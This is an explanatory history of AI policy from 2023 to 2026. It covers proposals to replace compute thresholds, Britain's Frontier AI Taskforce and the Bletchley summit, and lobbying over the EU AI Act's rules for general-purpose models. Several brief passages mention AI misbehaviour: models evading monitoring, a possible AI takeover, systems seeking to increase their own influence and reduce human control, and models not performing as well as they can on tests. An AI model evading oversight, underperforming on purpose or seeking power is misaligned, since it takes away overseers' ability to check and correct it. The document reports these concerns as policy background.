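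Companies have begun to propose replacements for computing thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator linked to the testing group METR who thought this "directionally much better than just compute", since it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses.

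Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical perplexity scores, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better perplexity score. Test conditions varied, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Limiting only the first stage of training could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

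Anthropic would instead measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI already contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. The proposal is close to the capability test that Altman preferred in 2023 but thought harder to write. Such a test is still harder to write, because a regulator can check a count of operations against chip and electricity records, while a capability test depends on good questions and on the model performing as well as it can.

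Compute could still be useful for monitoring companies, even if it is no longer a good way to classify models. Thomas Larsen, who led the Center for AI Policy when it asked for licences in 2023, now proposes using it this way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide all their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, but would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

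## London: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 Britain set up a team of researchers inside the government to test AI developers' models, then hosted a summit on the dangers such tests might reveal. It did not require developers to register or get a licence. AI safety nonprofits visibly helped staff and supply the team. Their role in the decision to focus on safety is harder to establish, because ministers had first announced the team mainly as a way to help the economy.

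### From adoption to safety in eight weeks

The white paper of 29 March left AI to existing regulators. Rappler described this as splitting responsibility between them. For example, the data protection regulator would deal with personal data and the medicines regulator with AI in health care.

On 24 April Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (foundation models are large general-purpose models). In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers talked mostly about productivity, better public services and "sovereign" British capability, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement. Safety mattered to them too, partly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted.

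A month later the emphasis had changed. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three executives signed the extinction statement published six days later. Sunak announced the summit in June.

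On 18 June he named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on AI, as the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. In eight weeks, the taskforce had gone from having a broad economic purpose to working mainly on safety. Hogarth renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

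Sunak gave his main speech on AI safety on 26 October. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023) reports that he listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud among the dangers, and mentioned the possibility of extinction while telling people not to be alarmed. He promised an AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. He also announced £2.5 billion for computing power.

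### What the summit produced

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit on 1–2 November. A draft dated 16 October had warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm". *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) also quoted a passage about systems that might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control, an idea that had been central to AI safety research for years.

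Six days after the summit ended, Matt Clifford, an investor who had represented Sunak in the negotiations, told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The countries had also agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, which Yoshua Bengio would chair, and to meet again in South Korea and France.

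The most practical result was an agreement in which nine AI companies promised to let governments test their next models for extreme risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before releasing them. Testers would use each model in the form the public would get, so they would need less access to a chatbot than to a model that anyone could download and modify. Britain had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory abandon the agreement the next day.

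### Appointments and research contracts

When Hogarth arrived in June, his department employed one researcher with experience of frontier models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join the civil service. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its research team's relevant experience had grown in 11 weeks from Rajkumar's three years to more than 50 years combined. Recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Redwood Research and a university centre on AI safety in Berkeley. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research.

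The first advisory board had seven members. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a family doctor who led the country's medical colleges. The others were Clifford, Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. If Christiano is counted as the nonprofits' representative, they had one of the seven seats, although Bengio shared many of their concerns.

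By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partner organisations and a team with 150 years of combined experience. Four of the partners worked mainly on severe risks from advanced AI: ARC Evals (ARC's model-testing team), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The others included RAND, a cybersecurity firm, a biosecurity consultancy and two British AI companies. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) describes three of the later partnerships as contracts, but Hogarth's progress reports don't give their value.

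Jeff Alstott led part of RAND's work for the taskforce. Hogarth announced the taskforce's partnership with RAND 12 days before Alstott recommended AI rules to the US Senate, so the British government and the Senate were drawing on some of the same people.

The taskforce also hired people known for studying present harms. Rumman Chowdhury joined to work on social effects, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to develop social tests for frontier models. Jade Leung joined around the same time as Chowdhury. She had worked at GovAI and then led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI.

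Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join, because the government could not match industry pay and had to compete on "mission". That helps explain why so many recruits came from the safety field, since people who think their work might prevent a catastrophe have an unusually strong reason to take a pay cut, and few others had the right skills. The nonprofits did not need to lobby for these jobs, though years of philanthropic grants had helped train people who could fill them.

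### Advice from think tanks and ControlAI's campaign

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, and GovAI tried to influence the government from outside, mainly through research and advice to officials. GO-Science (2023), the government's science advice office, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for a paper on future risks. Such consultation gives specialists a chance to shape how officials describe a problem, but a list of contributors does not show whose advice changed the text. Britain's lobbying register does not show this either, because it omits in-house advocates.

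ControlAI, which formed in October, campaigned openly. Its director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at the AI company Conjecture. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued that voluntary promises by AI companies were inadequate. They proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train models and an international consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic control.

The group also commissioned a YouGov poll. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), another campaign group's newsletter, reported that 60 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The group behind the newsletter put up a few billboards in London, and PauseAI planned a protest at Bletchley on the first day of the summit.

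ControlAI particularly opposed "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It thought these policies would let companies keep building more powerful systems without real limits. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI says it reversed an endorsement of the policies and kept them out of the summit's declaration. It also lists Sunak's speech about extinction among its achievements.

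The claim about the speech is hard to accept. Sunak had discussed existential threats with company heads five months before ControlAI existed, and in October he still called extinction unlikely. The claim about scaling policies is more plausible, because campaigners can sometimes get a phrase removed from a draft. Checking it would require the successive drafts and evidence of why officials changed them. The passages Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the 16 October draft urged companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not mention scaling policies.

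ControlAI's larger demands failed. No government at Bletchley accepted a cap on computing power, and the companies' promises about testing were voluntary, the kind of arrangement Miotti and Wasil had warned against.

### The Citizens' investigation

The Citizens, a nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, examined the taskforce's advisers before the summit. It published its findings in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* and a longer dossier, arguing that ties to large technology companies and effective altruism explained why the government was so focused on distant dangers.

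| Person | Role | Main interests listed by The Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's summit representative | Entrepreneur First, the investment company he co-founded, raised £130 million in 2022 from investors who included DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants from 2016; ServiceNow, a government supplier, bought a company he had co-founded |
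| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; co-founded ARC, which received money from effective altruist funders; sat on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund |
| David Krueger | Adviser on the research programme | Received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders and helped Mila obtain another $2.4 million |

The Krueger total comes from five awards that The Citizens listed. Two from Open Philanthropy were worth $1.25 million together, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000. The Long-Term Future Fund added $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund another $10,000. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" this money. Research grants usually pay for students, staff and equipment, so that phrase could make readers think he had become rich from them. The grants still gave him a reason to stay on good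 terms with the funders.

Christiano's case raises the clearest question about a conflict of interest. Hogarth announced Christiano's seat on the board and the partnership with ARC Evals in the same September report. The Citizens also noted that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. Karnofsky later advised ARC. Taxpayers could reasonably ask who chose ARC Evals and whether Christiano stayed out of the decision. The Citizens did not show that he took part in it.

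Bengio is a poor example of an adviser serving a company's interests, since in July he had asked the US Senate to require licences, which Google did not want. Clifford's connection to Hassabis was more relevant, because Clifford was the taskforce's vice-chair and Sunak's representative while the taskforce was negotiating access to DeepMind's models. He had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, but he intended to return and still had shareholders there.

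The Citizens identified no contract, research priority or item on the summit agenda that changed because of these interests. It mostly asked why the government had selected these people instead of researchers with a different outlook. Timing also weakens its explanation of the government's interest in distant dangers. Sunak had turned to safety by June, but Hogarth announced the appointments of Bengio, Christiano and Krueger in September. The three could have influenced the taskforce's later research, but their appointments more likely resulted from Sunak's turn to safety than caused it. Clifford is an exception, because he had been advising ministers on the taskforce since April.

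The government's published policy was strictest for Hogarth. He agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and officials promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. Everyone else came under the department's ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving government. The department did not answer when The Citizens asked what those rules meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so outsiders could not tell whether the rules worked well. Byline Times printed no replies from the four people in the table.

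Clifford later responded in Parliament to the broader charge of regulatory capture. He said that a company building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the summit had placed the burden on large developers, not small firms. This is a fair defence of testing large companies' models, but it leaves open whether people with ties to those companies should help negotiate the terms.

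### Protest over the guest list

More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The signatories included Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). Their examples of AI's effects included an algorithm firing someone and a lender profiling applicants by postcode. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI's future should not belong only to "tech bros and politicians".

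Clifford had said the venue had room for only 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The UK government also pointed to its consultation before the summit, and its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Participants raised bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, as well as frontier risks.

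However, most of this consultation took place after the government had published the summit's five objectives, so officials could hear many opinions and still leave the central subject unchanged. The critics wanted more than a chance to comment, because they thought the government had chosen the wrong priorities.

The letter's signatories had a stronger case about who set the agenda than about what the summit ignored. Bias was on the programme, and Clifford told MPs that the taskforce had demonstrated a model giving less ambitious advice when a user seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior official, said accounts of a split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with extinction were "massively oversold". Two signatories, Mozilla and AI Now, attended the summit, as did the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But the two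 signatories' attendance did little for the unions, which represented the workers the letter was about.

### Why Sunak took up AI safety

The simplest explanation is that Sunak thought it mattered. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, called him a techno-optimist who should be taken at his word, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. Gill also suggested that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office and many problems at home, may have seen leading the world's response to AI as his best chance of a legacy.

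The companies had better access to the government than any campaign group. Three chief executives discussed existential threats with the prime minister in May, and by June their companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The government needed this cooperation because no law required it. This gave the companies influence over what testing would involve, although accepting outside tests also took time and meant giving up some control. The nonprofits could have affected these conversations indirectly, since all three executives were familiar with their arguments.

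Britain was also looking for an international role after leaving the EU. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the summit something of a coup, because few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to follow Britain's lead on AI. In *A New National Purpose* (June 2023), Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, had urged the country to seize a "golden opportunity" for leadership. They proposed a national laboratory to study and test safe AI. Sunak's institute resembled it, which shows that support for the idea reached well beyond the safety nonprofits. They also proposed that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, but ministers had already announced this in April.

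TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) describes Clifford as an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms, who helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and believed he could bridge the gap between government and industry. Before the summit, he argued that leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment to Britain. That argument could appeal to a prime minister who wanted both growth and protection from disaster.

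The safety movement's ideas may have spread beyond the places where it lobbied. Matt Clifford told ChinaTalk that the risks people raised with him in China closely resembled those on an effective altruism forum, though he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Researchers can reach the same worry independently, but years of published work had given officials terms such as "loss of control" when they suddenly needed to describe the danger.

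The order of events suggests that the company heads and Sunak's own ambitions were the immediate causes of the turn to safety. The nonprofits' contribution is clearer afterwards, when Hogarth needed researchers, tests and a vocabulary for the summit.

### A permanent institute and a missing law

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Mian told MPs that the government had committed £100 million for that financial year and the next, and intended to keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, with Leung as chief technology officer. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it still tests leading models.

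Legislation moved much more slowly. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow AI bill for the legislative programme that the King announced on 7 November 2023, but the government left it out. Mian said the next day that ministers had no current plans for one, because they had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the necessary powers. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed updating. He asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him.

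Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill to create those rules. ControlAI now works in Britain and the United States and has written draft bills for both countries.

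## Brussels: the Future of Life Institute and the EU AI Act

The British government had not introduced an AI bill by the end of 2023, but the EU had been negotiating one since 2021. Advocates in Brussels could propose wording for a law that was likely to pass in some form, and anyone can compare their requests with what the EU enacted. The Future of Life Institute began suggesting changes to the bill in 2021, well before its pause letter made it widely known.

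### A law about uses

The Commission's April 2021 draft classified systems by intended use and put most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those duties therefore fell on firms that built such products with a general-purpose model, not on the model's developer. For example, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had to show that the tool met the Act's standards, although only OpenAI knew what was in the training data and could retrain the model. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating general-purpose systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

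The institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined that May, and the office had three staff by late 2022, according to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico report. The institute published its first proposals, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. It wanted providers to assess the risks of all of a system's intended uses, and the law to count damage to society even when each individual suffers very little, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a commentary on the paper.

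### Amendments before ChatGPT

EU governments, negotiating through the Council, first added an article on general-purpose systems under Slovenia's presidency in the second half of 2021. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the article still failed to address the harms these systems cause.

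By then the Future of Life Institute had drafted its own articles for the Act. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) would have required developers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and cybersecurity in full, and its other standards for high-risk systems as far as possible. Developers would also have had to consider foreseeable misuse and register their systems in an EU database. An independent body would have checked each developer's quality controls and technical documents before the system's release.

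The institute argued for this mostly by citing present harms and fairness to small firms. Researchers had found that one general-purpose system was biased against Muslims, and a flaw like that could spread to hundreds of products. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) credits part of the case to ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that small firms might be unable to make someone else's model comply. The institute also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of its definition.

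In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and Bits of Freedom. The letter called for duties on developers before their systems reached the market, as Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes. Microsoft, by contrast, told the Czech government, which then held the Council presidency, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to PYMNTS.

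The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, but governments had already spent the previous year drafting rules on general-purpose systems.

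### Parliament's text and two sets of requests

Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the members leading Parliament's work on the Act, proposed in March 2023 to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The MEP Axel Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament adopted a narrower position in June, with a new Article 28b that would have required developers of "foundation models" to show they had addressed foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was machine-generated and summarise the copyrighted material they had used in training.

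Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, welcomed much of this in July but wanted stronger duties for a wider group of systems. They asked for five main changes:

- one definition covering every general-purpose system, open-source or not
- checks on customers throughout a system's life, with access withdrawn if a customer's use became dangerous
- certification by accredited outside auditors before release
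- removal of the Council's exemption for developers that exclude high-risk uses
- a new EU agency, the AI Office, which developers would tell about planned releases

Their concern with definitions was partly that, if the law treated foundation models more strictly than other general-purpose systems, a developer might avoid the stricter rules by stopping other firms from building on its model.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit based in Boston, preferred to sort models into tiers. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, proposed some duties for more than 400 providers of generative systems, more for about 14 providers of general-purpose models, and all of them for about ten providers of the most advanced models. It recommended classifying models by how general their capabilities were, using training compute as an approximation until better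 measures were available.

### Deadlock in November

By October, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission were also discussing tiers. Their top tier, for "very capable foundation models", might have required regular checks by independent auditors. The press reported the idea on 17 October, but Microsoft had sent governments a paper dated 13 October arguing that duties should apply only to the most capable models. *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, treats this as evidence that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

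Google wanted negotiators to reject the extra tier. If they insisted on one, Google asked them to base it on tests of what models could do, not on computing power, and to leave the details to voluntary codes (Google, 2023).

France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up with about 18 employees that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, had said that Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany had its own contender, Aleph Alpha. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" after officials from the three countries met industry representatives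 in October.

The Commission circulated a compromise that shifted the focus from foundation models to general-purpose AI, according to the consultancy Publyon. On 27 November, a group of technology trade associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals contained unclear definitions.

The Future of Life Institute responded mostly in public. Uuk and the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn wrote an article arguing that leaving foundation models out of the Act would hurt start-ups, and the institute published a table comparing the main proposals. The Future Society had calls about the Act on 23 and 30 November with members of two commissioners' private offices. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. In *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), the institute credited "pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations,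 and many others" and did not claim the result as its own.

### The requests beside the final articles

The table compares the two groups' main requests from 2023 with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules for all general-purpose systems, including open-source | Future of Life Institute | Covers all general-purpose models, with lighter duties for most open ones |
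| Outside certification before release | Future of Life Institute | Absent; developers evaluate their own models |
| Checks on customers | Future of Life Institute | Absent; developers give documentation to firms that build on their models |
| No exemption for excluding high-risk uses | Future of Life Institute | Mostly granted |
| An independent EU agency | Future of Life Institute | An AI Office inside the Commission |
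| Stricter duties for a top tier, approximated by training compute | The Future Society | Granted, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations |

The compute threshold is the closest match. The Future Society had a call about the Act with a Commission official on 6 October, nine days after publishing its plan, and the press reported the tiered draft 11 days later. But Parliament had already proposed different duties for different kinds of model, and others were also suggesting compute, though Google had asked negotiators not to use it. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a paper from ORCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, recommended compute as the main measure for a first threshold. President Biden's order used a compute threshold more than five weeks before the EU deal. The Future Society may have influenced the choice, but negotiators could have got the idea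 from several sources.

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. A developer can't escape these duties by telling customers to avoid high-risk uses, which is most of what the Future of Life Institute wanted when it attacked the Council's exemption. Article 25 keeps a smaller version of that exemption. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help it comply, unless the provider had clearly ruled out that change.

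The institute did not get the outside certification requirement it had asked for. Article 55 lets developers of models with "systemic risk" carry out the required tests themselves, although the Commission can later evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Microsoft had asked governments in September to delete references to independent experts, and independent audits had been under discussion in October. The final text is closer to Microsoft's request than to the institute's.

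Similarities between the Act's wording and the institute's proposals are weaker evidence of influence. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and Brakel and Uuk had called the word "distinct" crucial. However, they had drawn their definition from the Council's and Parliament's texts, and Parliament's already had "distinctive tasks". The Act also defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole", a phrase the institute had wanted in the high-risk rules. But the institute had cited the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, and officials could have drawn on that law on their own.

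The institute may have had more success on manipulation. The Commission's draft banned only "subliminal" techniques, and Brakel thought this would leave loopholes. The final ban also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the objective or only the effect. The institute had warned in 2022 against requiring proof of an objective. It also had an ally in the negotiations, Tudorache, who was pushing for a broader ban.

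### Staff, budgets and meetings

The spending figure cited for the institute, €446,619, is for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes the institute's statement in the EU Transparency Register that the sum covers salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. The same entry lists six people whose EU advocacy work adds up to 3.25 full-time posts. The register has not required non-commercial groups to state a lobbying budget since September 2021, so the 2024 figure is only a rough guide to what the institute spent during the AI Act negotiations.

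LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), drawn from the register, gives 2023 data for the other group. Four people did the equivalent of two full-time jobs on EU policy. The organisation's total budget was €1,990,992, but this also paid for work outside the EU. It named five large contributors:

| Contributor | Amount in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments | €750,000 | 38% |
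| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The Future of Life Institute, which was still funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's gift, provided almost a fifth of The Future Society's budget. The two groups were therefore not fully independent voices, although their proposals differed. The register contains less information about the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for other donors.

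Companies met EU policymakers far more often than civil society did. *Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in the part of 2023 it covered. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI by 12 October. Of these, 185 were with industry, including seven with OpenAI, and about one in ten were with civil society.

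Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share of senior Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent, down from 87 per cent in its November study. Late meetings with groups such as The Future Society may explain part of the drop. Even by the lower figure, companies had much better access than other groups. These counts leave out meetings with lower-level Commission staff, and no comparable record exists for the national governments that nearly blocked the rules.

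A small team could still be useful to officials who lacked technical help. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, called the institute's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. The institute also ran a website explaining the Act and sent out a regular newsletter about it, which gave it a way to reach people who would never have agreed to a meeting about extinction.

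### Others who wanted duties on developers

Many people with no interest in extinction risk made the same central request. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* presents a policy brief led by researchers including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, all known for work on present harms. They argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt the original developers. Another 57 people and organisations signed the brief.

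In July 2023, AlgorithmWatch helped organise a workshop in Amsterdam where academics and civil society groups worked out their own recommendations for these systems (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). EDRi's Sarah Chander thought Parliament's June text was too weak on foundation models.

Smaller businesses disagreed. The European Digital SME Alliance supported the final Act, according to The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024). Firms that built on other companies' models had an interest in moving costs to the developers. Mistral was also small, but it developed models, so the same change would have raised its costs. About 150 European companies signed a letter opposing Parliament's approach.

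Parliament's negotiators had their own reasons to hold out in November. They had added foundation models to their position after ChatGPT became a public sensation, and giving way completely would have left the EU's main AI law with few provisions on the best-known AI product in the world. The advocates supplied arguments and draft wording, but only Parliament could reject a law that lacked rules for foundation models.

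### Complaints from digital rights campaigners

Corporate Europe Observatory shared the view that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. It argued that the warnings also helped large technology companies by giving them access to senior politicians and letting them make voluntary promises about a distant future. NEWS.am reports a similar worry about the Future of Life Institute, and unease about its links to Elon Musk and effective altruism.

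The observatory's complaint fits the company executives who toured European capitals better than the institute. The institute, alongside EDRi and Access Now, asked for binding duties that Google and Microsoft were trying to weaken. *Byte by byte* does not name the institute, and it uses The Future Society's research to support its case against the companies.

The institute had different priorities from the rights groups. Neither its 2022 nor its 2023 recommendations had a section on police use of facial recognition, one of the rights groups' main concerns, although the 2022 paper asked for a right of complaint. Those groups also had less money for their own campaigns. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records €1.8 million in support for 38 organisations across Europe, an average of about €47,000 each. The total was less than The Future Society's budget.

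### The rules after July 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

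Companies could also lobby over the code of practice, which spells out how developers can meet the Act's duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that companies used their access to weaken the code. Brakel and Uuk had warned in 2023 that without an independent agency the Act could become a "paper tiger". The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, later used the same phrase about the finished law, citing its unclear rules and the EU's limited capacity to enforce them.

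The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the start date for the general-purpose duties. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review, and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. Developers of general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft barely covered, now have to follow the Act, while the main rules the Commission wrote for providers of recruitment and credit-scoring software do not yet apply.

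## Did warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute and digital rights groups often asked for the same duties on developers, but they disagreed much more in public debate. Many researchers who study present harms thought warnings of extinction were drawing attention and money away from people whom AI systems were already hurting.

### The charge and its authors

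The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. Axbom (2023) quotes their reply, which calls it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They thought such language made software seem to have a will of its own and hid the responsibility of the companies that built it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

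Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a similar complaint. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she said the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. Her worries included the dominance of Google and Microsoft, and the jobs of creative workers. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR gave a longer list of harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

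Critics continued to make this charge after the letter. In 2025 the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* described 2023 as a year when existential concerns "often eclipsed" material harms in policy fights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accepted that long-term risks deserve attention, but objected to the "outsized resources" behind longtermism and effective altruism and to reasoning that lets a speculative catastrophe outweigh any present injustice.

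These critics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that attention is limited, so a politician who worries about extinction has less time for someone whose loan application an algorithm rejected. The second is that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests. The third is that donors give far too much to studying catastrophe compared with present harms.

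### What the public worries about

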